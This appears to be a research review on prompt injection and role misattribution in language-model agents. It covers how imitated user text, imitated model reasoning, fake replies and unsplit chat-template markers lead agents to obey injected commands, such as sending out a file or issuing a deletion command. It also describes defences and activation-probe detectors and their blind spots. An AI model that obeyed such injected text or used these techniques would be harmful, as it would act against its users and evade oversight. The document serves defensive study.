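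A successful attack could mean that the model misattributed the command to the user, or that it represented the source correctly and followed the command anyway. Changing only the command's apparent source can help distinguish these explanations. If misattribution matters, the model should follow the command more often when the role score shows that it represents the command more strongly as the user's. If the model follows the command regardless of its source, the score should make little difference.

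### Attack success at different role scores

Ye and colleagues first checked this with the imitation reasoning for 313 harmful requests. Each imitation had an original version and a rewrite in plain prose, which made 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The researchers grouped the attempts by reasoning score. The success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

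A smooth rise like this can appear even if the score has no influence of its own. Suppose every original succeeded 90% of the time and every rewrite 9%, whatever their scores. The lowest-scoring group, all rewrites, would succeed 9% of the time, the highest-scoring group, all originals, 90%, and an evenly mixed group about 50%. Success would rise with the score only because originals score higher and work better.

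Mogford found a similar result in the small replication on gpt-oss-20b, where the reasoning score no longer predicted success among texts of the same style. With 16 requests, Mogford could easily have missed a weak relationship. But Charles Ye, replying as charlescye, accepted that the score predicts poorly within one style, and suggested that the correlation appears only when the reasoning scores vary a lot.

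The test on agents is stronger because the injected command never changes. Ye and colleagues drew 1,000 attempts from their 212 framings of one command, placed in ten Wikipedia articles, and recorded whether the agent sent out the file. It did so in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

Framings that name the user might simply be better attacks for some unrelated reason. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that includes the role each framing names:

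$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,[\text{names user}] - 0.64\,[\text{names tool}]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds and $U$ is the command's user score, from 0 to 1. Each bracket equals 1 if the framing names that role and 0 otherwise. The baseline framing names the assistant.

The coefficient of 6.01 is for a change across the whole scale of the user score. A smaller rise of 0.3 adds $6.01 \times 0.3 \approx 1.8$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1.8} \approx 6$. For a framing that names the assistant, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the predicted success rate from 17% to 56%. The coefficient's standard error is 1.30, so the 95% range for the sixfold increase in odds is about 3 to 13.

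The other two coefficients are harder to explain under the simplest version of the theory, in which the label affects compliance only by changing the role representation. At the same user score, the odds of compliance are $e^{0.84+0.64} \approx 4.4$ times higher for a framing that names the user than for one that names a tool. If the theory were right and the probe measured the role representation perfectly, the label would add nothing once the regression included the score. Either the probe is an imperfect measure, which is likely, or the label also affects compliance in another way.

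### Predicting who wins a conflict between system and user

The role scores also predict failures that involve no injection. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts from Geng and colleagues' collection, where the system message and the user's message give conflicting instructions. They computed the ratio of system score to user score before gpt-oss-20b began its reply, and used it to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction.

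The reported AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that the prediction ranks a conflict the user won above one the user lost. The ratio of role scores reached 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length, 0.60 for the average size of the activations, and 0.52 for a control with shuffled outcomes.

If both outcomes were about equally common, an AUC of 0.74 from 160 cases has a standard error of about 0.04, so the lead over prompt length is probably real. But prompt length is an easy baseline to beat. Models prefer some formats and languages regardless of who asks for them, so the type of conflict already does a lot to predict which instruction the model follows. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran their own conflicts on gpt-oss-20b, a classifier given only the conflict, the phrasing styles and which side had which instruction reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, which isn't directly comparable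 with an AUC of 0.74. Adding the role scores to such a classifier would show whether they contribute anything beyond the type of conflict.

### The argument against a hidden common cause

Mogford compares the role probe to a thermometer, which can show who is ill, but cooling the thermometer doesn't cure anyone. Some other feature of the text might raise both the role score and the success rate.

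In public comments, charlescye answered with an argument from economics. The researchers can't adjust the role representation directly because they don't know exactly which direction in the activations encodes it. They can instead change the framing, which economists would call an instrument, and check whether the user score and the success rate change together.

If the role representation and success do vary together, there are three possible explanations. Success might affect the role representation, but the researchers measure the score before the model generates anything, which rules this out. A hidden cause might affect both, or the role representation might affect success. A hidden cause would have to vary with the genuine role markers when the text stays the same, because the probe learned only from such variation. It would also have to respond to written claims about the sender and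 influence compliance. He argues that anything meeting all these conditions is either the role's identity or a component of it.

This rules out many ordinary alternatives, such as a more persuasive command. The weak point is the phrase about a component, which could also describe a representation that means roughly "this is an instruction to carry out". A genuine user marker would strengthen that representation, since training teaches models to act on user messages. A written claim that the user is speaking could strengthen it too, and the representation would plainly influence compliance.

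Ye and colleagues define a role as encoding who is speaking, how to interpret the text and what to generate next. Under that definition, a model that represents a sentence as something to act on is representing part of the sentence's role. But on the rival account, the model could do this while correctly representing that the sentence came from a web page. The argument therefore makes a wholly unrelated cause unlikely, but doesn't establish whether the model is mistaken about who sent the text or about what to obey.

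An instrument must also affect the outcome only through the variable of interest. A second route from the label to the outcome would explain the effect of the label that remains in the regression, but so would measurement error in the probe.

### Editing the activations instead of the text

Researchers could avoid the problem of a second route by altering only the role representation and leaving every character of the prompt unchanged. If success then rose, the wording couldn't be responsible. They would also need to show that some edit of this kind can change the model's behaviour, because otherwise a null result would be uninformative. A random edit of the same size should have no such effect. If it did, a positive result could come from general disruption.

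Mogford's attempts ran into both difficulties. Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction raised the reasoning score but not the success rate. Rewritten imitations succeeded 25% of the time and originals 75%, even with the score at about 0.93 for both. That looked like strong evidence that the score has no influence on success.

Mogford then steered along a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attacks. Moving refused prompts towards compliance lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, and moving successful ones towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. The method could hardly change the outcome with any direction, so Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

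A more forceful method, replacing the original imitation's activations with those of its rewrite at three layers, lowered success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of equal size lowered it just as much. When Mogford amplified only the part of the activations that the role probe reads, the effect was no different from amplifying a random part with the same number of dimensions.

Ye and colleagues don't claim that the probe's direction is the cause, so none of this counts much against them. In his comments, charlescye describes the direction as a measurement downstream of the real role feature, and says that the team's early steering results looked good but proved fragile. Evidence from other groups is mixed. In *CounterSteer*, steering along the user-role direction worked on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B.

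*Readable Before Actionable* tried a narrower edit on Qwen-2.5-7B. For 100 pairs of prompts, it replaced one prompt's position along the role direction with the other's and left the rest of the representation unchanged. Swaps in the later layers had large effects on which tool the model chose. However, the two prompts in each pair also called for different tools, so the swap tests how sensitive the choice is to that direction but doesn't isolate the effect of changing the sender.

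Comparing the same command under a user label and a tool label would give a better direction for this test, because the wording would be identical. If moving along that direction raised success and random moves didn't, correlation alone could no longer explain the results. The edit still wouldn't show whether the direction represents the sender or the meaning "act on this". To distinguish these, researchers would need a task where knowing the sender leads to a different action from obeying, like the guessing game Li and colleagues used when they edited the self-index.

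### Conflicts that models register and still get wrong

Other researchers instead look for models that detect a conflict between instructions but fail to resolve it as the hierarchy requires. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in JSON and to reply in plain English, and gave them to eight models. Without a conflict, every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. When the system message and the user's message conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 96% down to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B.

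The researchers also put both instructions in a single user message. The middle column below shows how many percentage points more often each model followed an instruction in the system message than one placed first in that user message. The last column shows how many replies to the system-user conflicts mentioned the clash or the ranking of roles.

| Model | Effect of the system message | Replies that mention the conflict |
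|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 | 5.9% |

Mentioning a conflict clearly doesn't mean a model will resolve it in the system message's favour. Geng and colleagues found the same in the six models they tested, which rarely acknowledged a conflict and often broke the hierarchy even when they did. Gemma-3-27B mentions conflicts most often, but its chat template has no system role and puts the system message into the user's turn. The model can detect that two instructions clash, but it has no marker showing which one ranks higher.

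Moving an instruction into the system message makes Llama-3.1-8B less likely to follow it. A tendency to answer the latest message, like the one Laddha and colleagues found in Qwen 3, could produce the −29 even if the model doesn't rank senders by authority.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues' main evidence is a probe that predicts from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, before the reply begins, whether the model will follow the system or the user. They correctly conclude that a model can side with the user while its activations contain a readable signal about the conflict. But that signal predicts which instruction the model will follow, not who sent each one. A model that had misattributed the system's instruction to the user would also have settled on an outcome by then. Role scores for the system's instruction in the same trials would show whether Llama-3.1-8B had attributed it correctly before ignoring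 it.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examines how the two instructions compete inside the same model. For each prompt, Zeng estimated how much each instruction's tokens raised or lowered the model's score for the first token of its reply, and took effects in opposite directions as a sign that the model had detected the conflict. The effects were opposed in 25.6% of system-user conflicts, but in only 16.4% of conflicts where the user's message attributed one instruction to a majority of people. Among the cases with opposed effects, the system's instruction prevailed in 10.9% of the system-user conflicts, and the majority's instruction prevailed in 71.7% of the majority conflicts.

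The measure of coming out ahead is less informative than it sounds. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two contributions, Zeng gives instruction $A$ the share

$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}$$

and counts $A$ as the winner if its share is positive and $B$'s is negative. Suppose $C_A = -3$ and $C_B = 1$. Then $S_A = 1.5$ and $S_B = -0.5$, so $A$ wins, although it pushed against the token the model chose. The share records which push was larger, not which instruction the reply obeyed. Opposing pushes also show only that the instructions are incompatible. A model could register this without any idea of who gave them.

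### What models can report when someone asks

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used the models' written reasoning to find where compliance fails. A model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which ones prevail, and write a reply that follows that decision. Kariyappa and Suh assigned each failure to the first of these steps that went wrong. To make the task harder, they inserted four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user's conflicting request.

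With no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly identified the instructions but resolved the conflict wrongly. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to mention the system's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks came mainly at the last step.

The researchers give one example of a failure at the last step, from a model they don't name. The system message contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the reply.

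A reply like that can't result from misattribution if the reasoning reflects what the model was doing. Kariyappa and Suh treat the reasoning as imperfect evidence. Their scheme also doesn't isolate misattribution, because it counts both confusing the source of an instruction and ranking the sources wrongly as failures to resolve the conflict.

In a simpler test, the system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. It stayed in English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet when the researchers separately asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, the model almost always answered correctly at every conversation length.

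The model therefore still had access to the information. But the question prompted it to look for a conflict, which an ordinary request doesn't do, so the correct answers don't show that the model had noticed the conflict when it wrote in French. It may not have checked for one, which is different from mistaking the sender or knowingly ignoring the rule.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models often recognise a forgery and act on it in the same reply. It placed a fabricated record in the prompt and counted how often models issued a deletion command. When not told to reflect on the record, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro issued the command in all 150 trials, and the two Claude models never did.

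The study then ran 3,000 trials with an added instruction to reflect. Models expressed doubt in 2,508 of them and issued the command in 509, but did both in only 25. If doubting and deleting were unrelated, about $2{,}508 \times 509 / 3{,}000 \approx 426$ trials would have contained both.

The wording of the added instruction strongly affected the results. Under one version, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and issued the command in 6. Under a longer version, which asked whether claims seemed authentic but ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, it expressed no doubt and issued the command every time. The absence of expressed doubt is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a forgery, because a model told to proceed has little reason to mention its doubts. But models that did express doubt rarely acted on the forged claim.

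### Failures that fit each account

Misattribution best explains attacks whose success depends much more on the apparent author than on the argument. Imitation reasoning is the clearest case, since absurd justifications written in the style of the model's reasoning worked about as well as plausible ones, while plausible ones in plain prose mostly failed. The results of changing the labels on a fixed command also fit this explanation, at least on gpt-oss-20b.

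A model that mistakes a command for the user's doesn't always follow it. When Ye and colleagues hid a user-like command in web pages, it succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on the other models they tested. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning and approved the command raised success to between 56% and 70% on every model. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model would probably refuse the command alone because it conflicts with the original task, but treats the imitation as a sign that it has already reasoned about the command. So one attack may depend on two misattributions, of the command to the user and of the reasoning to the model, and a high user score for the command measures only the first.

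The rival account better explains failures in which no text imitates another source. When Gemma-4-31B switches to French, the request does come from the user, and the model can state that the request breaks a higher-ranked rule. The Qwen 3 models tend to follow the latest message, which they could do without confusing one sender with another. The reply that leaked the secret code looks like a failure to carry out a correct decision. Better source tracking would probably not fix any of these failures.

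Conflicts between system and user instructions on gpt-oss-20b are an intermediate case. The role scores predict fairly well which instruction the model follows, but nobody has shown that they still do after accounting for the type of conflict.

How much misattribution explains may also depend on training. In his comments, charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models trust their own reasoning less and give less weight to roles in general. If he is right, role scores should predict compliance less well in those models than in gpt-oss-20b, the only model for which Ye and colleagues report such predictions.

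## Ways to make models keep track of sources, and to detect when they fail

The software that serves a model has the true role of every token, but it conveys this to the model only through a few marker tokens around each message. Some researchers therefore give the model the source of every token directly. Others leave the model unchanged, read from its activations which role it assigns to each token, and compare that with the true role.

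### A source vector for every token

Suppose the museum's web page is 2,000 tokens long, with a role marker of a few tokens at the top and the visitor's comment near the end. To identify the comment's source correctly, the model has to rely on that distant marker, while the misleading wording is in the comment itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that a signal confined to so few tokens is likely to fade in long contexts.

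Wu and colleagues look up a second vector, for the token's source, and add it to the token's usual one:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token and $h_m$ is its source: system, user, data or the model's own output. Every word of the visitor's comment then gets the "data" vector. The software sets $h_m$, so whoever writes the web page controls only $x_m$. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 components, the four extra vectors add only 16,384 parameters to the existing eight billion.

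The model still has to learn to use these signals, and ordinary conversations don't require it to, because source and style agree in them. But the new signals make the correct cue easier to find, so training should make the model rely on it more.

Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-13B with and without source vectors, and with either typed headings or special tokens separating instructions from data. They then tested each version with 17 kinds of attack, which hid an instruction in the data telling the model to print a certain word. One of the hardest kinds to resist was a fake reply, which uses typed labels to imitate the end of the model's answer and the start of a new user message. The table shows how often each version resisted the attacks.

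| Separators | Source vectors | Ordinary training: all attacks | Ordinary training: fake reply | Attack training: all attacks | Attack training: fake reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed headings | No | 24.8% | 4.8% | 90.0% | 70.2% |
| Typed headings | Yes | 24.5% | 5.3% | 94.6% | 81.7% |
| Special tokens | No | 24.8% | 7.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Special tokens | Yes | 51.0% | 40.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

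With ordinary training, neither special tokens nor source vectors helped much alone, but together they doubled resistance. After training on attacks, models with special tokens alone resisted nearly everything, leaving almost nothing for the vectors to improve. That training had included fake replies, but not attacks that put the injected text at both the start and the end of the data. Against those attacks, the vectors raised average resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. The models' general ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

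A further test by Wu and colleagues weakens the case that the gains come from better source tracking. They used Llama-3-8B and the simplest attack, a bare instruction added to the data. After ordinary training, source vectors raised resistance from 64.4% to 82.2%. When the researchers gave the data the *user's* vector instead, resistance fell only to 76.4%, so about two thirds of the gain survived a false label on the injected words. That part of the gain may have come from the vectors on the rest of the conversation, or from chance differences between training runs. In the version trained on attacks, the false label lowered resistance from 87.0% to 76.9%, below the 83.7% reached without source vectors. Training on attacks therefore seems to have made the model rely more on the labels.

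### Rotating the vectors of untrusted text

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, leave the vectors of instructions alone and turn the vectors of data by 90 degrees. Their rotation takes the components in pairs and changes each pair $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-x_2, x_1)$. A token with the vector $(3, 1, 2, 5)$ becomes $(-1, 3, -5, 2)$ when it appears in data. The new vector has the same length and is at right angles to the old one, since

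$$3(-1) + 1(3) + 2(-5) + 5(2) = 0$$

The method adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to adapt to the rotated vectors. The researchers fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary examples with no attacks. This took at most three hours per model on eight data-centre GPUs.

They then put an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model gets a high separation score if it follows the instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. Rotation raised the score on all six models, by 12 to 44 percentage points, compared with versions that had only special tokens and a written explanation of which part was which. On four sets of indirect prompt injections, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

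Zverev and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minor, and no model lost more than three points on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following. But the share of ordinary instructions that the model carried out fell from 70.3% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral 7B. The researchers attribute Mistral's drop to a brittle measure. That may be right, but Mistral also had the largest gain in separation, and that gain is weaker evidence for the method if the model was carrying out fewer instructions of any kind.

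The evidence that the model uses the signal is stronger here than in the earlier study. When the researchers gave the injected words ordinary vectors and changed nothing else, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often. They also trained linear classifiers to tell instructions from data in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers were perfect at the first layer with either rotation or an added source vector. In later layers, they remained the most accurate with rotation, but with an added vector they fell to roughly the ordinary model's level.

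That drop fits another of their findings, that added source vectors barely helped. On two of the four sets of injections, the average differed from the ordinary model's by less than 0.1 points. Both groups tested added vectors on Llama-2-13B against fake replies, but Wu and colleagues' version resisted 40.4% of them, while Zverev and colleagues' resisted only 1.4%. The training examples and prompts differed, so the benefit of an added vector may depend heavily on such details.

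### Repeating the signal at every layer

If an added vector fades on its way through the network, a natural remedy is to add it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give each layer its own small table of source vectors. At layer $j$, a token with activation $x$ and privilege level $k$ becomes

$$x' = x + S_j[k]$$

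The method uses three levels, for instructions, data and the model's response. It adds a vector at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and once more after the last, so it needs $33 \times 3 \times 4096 \approx 400{,}000$ extra parameters, or 0.005% of the model.

The two researchers trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on attacks, using the same procedure for each of three ways to mark sources: special tokens, source vectors at the input, and source vectors at every layer. In the hardest tests, the attacker can compute how each token affects the model's output and searches for a string that makes the injection succeed. Adding source vectors at every layer cut the success rate of these attacks by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier methods, with little loss of usefulness. For example, an attack that worked 46% of the time against an earlier method would work between 5% and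 29% of the time.

This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks because the attacker adapts to each model. But such a search usually finds odd strings of tokens rather than fluent requests that sound like the user, so it provides little evidence about role confusion. The rotation results are also evidence against the idea that a signal given only at the input must fade.

Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman proposed a closely related method, "role embeddings", in January 2025. It adds a vector for the role at every token, and one variant adds it at several layers. According to Edelman and colleagues, this too made models more resistant to prompt injection.

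### Gaps in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama had learned to treat whatever text came first as trustworthy. They marked the source of the text by leaving a gap in the transformer's position numbers between the system message and the user's message. If the last token of the system message is number 8, the first token of the user's message would normally be number 9. With a gap of 512, it becomes 521, and the count continues from there.

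The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on their attack-free examples with and without a gap. The figures are the percentages of correct replies under attack.

| Attack | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, first set | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Extraction, second set | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Extraction, third set | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
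| Granting access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap did very little harm. On harmless password checks, Llama's accuracy fell from 98% to 96%, and its replies to ordinary prompts differed from the original model's no more than they did after standard fine-tuning. The gap also made both models less sensitive to opening remarks placed before the main instruction. But on the attacks in the last two rows, swapping the contents of system and user messages in the training data had helped Llama much more than the gap did.

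A gap is also a weaker signal than a source vector. Llama's attention uses the distance between two tokens, so the gap affects only comparisons across the boundary, not those between words inside the user's message. Across the boundary, 512 missing positions look much like 512 tokens of intervening text, so a long message could in principle produce the same distances. The experiments had only one boundary, between system and user, while an agent's conversation has dozens.

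### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) proposes a more radical change, splitting the single sequence into separate streams for the user, the system, the model's reasoning and its output. The model can attend from one stream to another. The main purpose is speed, since a model with a single sequence can't read new input while it is thinking or writing.

Separate streams could also help with attribution. If web pages had their own stream, nothing on a page could look like the start of the user's next message, because the user's messages would arrive in a different stream. Edelman and colleagues list this design among those that increased resistance to prompt injection. It would take the most work to adopt of these ideas, because developers would have to fine-tune their models on a new conversation format and serve them with software that handles several streams at once.

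### The test that is mostly missing

These results don't show how well the methods would work against text that imitates both a user's style and a user's markers. Edelman and colleagues found that combination especially dangerous. In their test environment, such injections succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 72.5% of the time on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They point out that the studies of added source vectors, role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams didn't test imitations of special tokens.

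The fake replies come closest to imitating a real conversation. They copy its layout in typed labels, although the command to print a word doesn't sound much like a real user. In Wu and colleagues' tests without attack training, added vectors raised resistance to these replies from 7% to 40%. Zverev and colleagues' published averages imply that rotation raised resistance from about 3% to 15% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 3% to 38% on Llama 2 13B, and from zero to 55% on Qwen2.5 7B. When the fake reply appeared both before and after the genuine data, the rotated Llama 3.1 did no better than the ordinary one (15.9% against 14.9%), and the rotated Mistral did worse (76.4% against 98.1%). So a signal on every token helps against imitated structure, but without attack training, many attacks usually still succeed.

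One advantage of rotation, in theory, is that the template's special tokens keep their normal vectors while everything on a web page gets rotated. If a badly configured tokenizer let a genuine special token through from the page, the model would still receive a different vector from the one that opens a real message. Zverev and colleagues say that this prevents attackers from taking over a role with imitation markers. But rotation only guarantees that the input vectors differ, and the model might still treat them alike. Zhan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 accepted several substitutes for its marker's vector, though none was a rotated one. A small experiment could test this by putting imitation markers and a user's style into rotated text.

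The experiments on source vectors, rotation and position gaps also leave open whether the methods work in larger models, since the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The signal can only be as accurate as the role the software assigns, and the software still assigns "user" to a letter that the user pastes in, even if someone else wrote it.

### Comparing the model's reading with the true role

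Detection doesn't require changing the model. The serving software has a record that the museum's page is a tool result. If a role probe classifies the activations on part of that page as anything other than tool output, the model has probably misattributed that part, and the software can raise an alarm before the agent acts. Ye and colleagues left open whether role probes could serve as detectors, and Edelman and colleagues built a detector with the probes they trained on conversations of random tokens.

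Their detector gives each tool result the score of its most suspicious token. An average would be easy to defeat. If ten tokens on a 2,000-token page scored 100% as coming from someone other than the tool and the rest scored zero, the average would be only 0.5%, and an attacker could lower it further by adding harmless text. Using the maximum prevents this dilution, but the probe must be extremely reliable. To keep false alarms to one in a thousand clean pages of this length, the probe could misfire on only about one token in two million, assuming errors on different tokens are independent.

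The probes seem reliable. Edelman and colleagues tested them on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B with 2,156 clean conversations and several thousand that contained an injection. The injections ranged from plain text in a user's style to complete imitations of the chat format. The researchers excluded injections that never fooled the model in eight attempts, because an agent can handle those without help. On both models, the probes could catch more than 99% of the remaining injections with no false alarms.

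The strength of the claim "without a single false alarm" depends on the size of the test. Zero errors in 2,156 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/2156 \approx 0.14\%$, at 95% confidence. An agent that reads 10,000 documents a day could therefore raise as many as 14 false alarms a day. The result also comes from the threshold that performed best on the test data, but a threshold set to allow 0.1% false alarms on those data flagged none of the 1,000 clean conversations in the researchers' test of self-report.

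The detector also takes little compute, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe only multiplies them by a fixed list of weights. Asking the model who sent each passage would mean running it again for every question.

### Against classifiers trained on attacks

The more obvious way to build a detector is to train a classifier on clean and injected text. Edelman and colleagues did this with linear probes on the same activations, using 400 clean and 400 injected conversations. They trained some probes only on injections in a user's style, and others also on injections with imitation markers. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, both kinds did worse on new injections than the role probes, whose training data contained no injections or even coherent sentences. The probes trained without imitation markers did worst.

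One explanation is that a classifier trained on attacks learns patterns specific to those attacks, as the fine-tuned defences did, while a role probe learns how the model represents a source. However, the role probes were trained on about 1.4 million tokens and the attack classifiers on only 12,800 (16 from each of 800 conversations). Random conversations are easier to collect than realistic attacks, so the extra data is a fair practical advantage for role probes, but the experiment can't show how much of their lead comes from predicting the role. It also compared them only with linear probes, not with larger, separate filter models.

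### What the alarm misses

The detector responds only when the model misattributes text. If a model correctly attributes an instruction to a web page but follows it anyway, the role probe's output matches the true role, and the detector doesn't respond. The Qwen 3 models' tendency to follow the latest message could cause such failures. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the detector.

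The probe's coarse labels further limit what it can detect. Because they group the user and the assistant together, it cannot flag a user who imitates the model's reasoning, the attack that worked so well on OpenAI's models. A probe with a separate label for each role might catch this attack, but it would also have more ways to misfire.

The clean conversations in the test set were ordinary agent tasks, so false alarms could also look different elsewhere. A forum thread, a saved chat or the visitor's comment about cafés may sound enough like a user to mislead the model with no attacker involved. An alarm would then correctly detect the model's confusion but would not be a sign of an attack. How often this happens will depend on what an agent reads.

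A determined attacker might look for text that fools the model without changing the probe's score. The scripted answer that defeated self-report didn't fool the probes, but it targeted only the model's stated answer, and Edelman and colleagues report no attack optimised against the probe itself. The next step would be to try such an attack on an open model, where an attacker can compute both the model's behaviour and the probe's score.

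### Probes that developers already use

Such a detector needs access to the model's activations, so only the developer can run it on a closed model. At least one developer, Anthropic, does something similar. Edelman and colleagues cite its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 as describing linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions.

Detecting injected instructions is a broader aim than detecting mistaken roles, because it could include instructions that the model follows even after it has correctly identified them as text from a web page. Academic detectors also take this broader approach. PIShield trains linear classifiers on a model's internal features for clean and injected inputs, and another method looks for changes in the activations that suggest the model has drifted from its task. If such detectors learn from a fixed collection of attacks, they may miss unfamiliar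 ones, and a role probe should help catch those. The two kinds of detector fail in different cases, and running both would add little computation.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well Anthropic's probes work. The combined imitations succeeded in every trial that Edelman and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 5 in their own environment. But a probe can flag a message without stopping the agent, and the probes may not have been running on the interface the researchers used. Anthropic's probes could be compared directly with the role probes if their catch rate and false-alarm rate on role imitations were published.

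## What this means for agents that read untrusted content

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a Saturday trip to the museum with a friend. The agent reads the museum's web page and the friend's email, saves a note about the opening hours, and hands the ticket booking to a second agent, which reports back. At each step, a model receives text in a role that may not match its author.

| Step | Who wrote the words | Role in which a model receives them |
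|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the web page | The museum and its visitors | Tool |
| It opens the email | The friend | Tool, or a labelled block inside a user message |
| It loads its note in a later session | The agent, drawing on the page | Often user, sometimes system |
| The second agent receives the booking task | The first agent, drawing on the page and the email | User |
| The first agent receives the report | The second agent, drawing on whatever it read | Tool or user |

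In the first two rows, the "tool" role is correct, but it covers both the museum's own text and the visitor's comment about cafés. The comment can pass for the user's words there only if it misleads the model. Further down the table, the first agent may copy the comment into the booking task. The second agent then receives it after a genuine user marker, so even a model that follows the markers perfectly will attribute it to the user.

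### Imitated requests in tool results

Ye and colleagues' web-page tests show the first kind of failure. A hidden command rarely worked by itself on most models, but it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts when imitation reasoning was added.

Attack success rates depend partly on how readily a model does the task for anyone, so Edelman and colleagues divide theirs by the success rate when a genuine user makes the request. For each model, they drew over a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's simulated workplace. In the control runs, the user asked for the attacker's task after the agent had finished the user's task. In the injected runs, the user asked only for the user's task, and a tool result contained an imitation of a longer conversation in which the user also asked for the attacker's task.

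| Model | User makes the request | Request is injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The 104% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error of 100%, so it doesn't show that the model is more likely to carry out injected requests than real ones. Sonnet 5 has a much lower ratio than Opus 5 but carried out more of the injected requests, because it accepts more of these tasks regardless of who asks. A developer choosing a model therefore needs both the injected rate, which measures how often these particular attacks succeed, and the ratio, which suggests how much protection would remain if an attacker asked for something the agent normally does for its user.

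The test conditions favoured the attacker because the injected text could contain any characters, including line breaks and quotation marks. The tokenizer still split any special tokens. AgentDojo normally puts tool output into YAML, a text format for data that replaces some characters with codes, so an imitated conversation no longer has the layout of a real one.

Edelman and colleagues repeated the test on two models with escaped output. On GPT-5.4, the ratio was 87% with YAML and 83% with JSON, another common data format. On Opus 5, it was 84% with JSON, but the researchers found no attack that worked with YAML. Each ratio has a 95% range of roughly eight to ten points either way. Escaping therefore helps, but unevenly. If Opus 5 identified the sender from the genuine markers, the tool's data format shouldn't matter.

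### Markers that the standard setting misses

Those imitations consisted of ordinary tokens. A tool result that contains genuine special tokens can be more dangerous. The usual protection is a Hugging Face option that splits them, but Zhan and colleagues found that it often protects only part of the chat format. The option splits only tokens that a tokenizer's configuration declares special. Many configurations include role markers but omit the markers around tool calls, tool results or reasoning, which therefore stay whole.

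The researchers examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers met some basic technical conditions. These models share 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, covering 255 models, the option missed between 1 and 19 markers of this kind that an attacker could place in a message, with a median of 4. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have such gaps, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss don't. The survey selected models by downloads, so it doesn't show how many working agents use these models or have the option switched on.

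To test whether the gap matters, Zhan and colleagues built imitations using only the missed markers, which are enough to imitate a second tool result but not a system message. On four models, the attacks succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the markers were left whole than when they were split. These attacks still succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than the imitated system messages.

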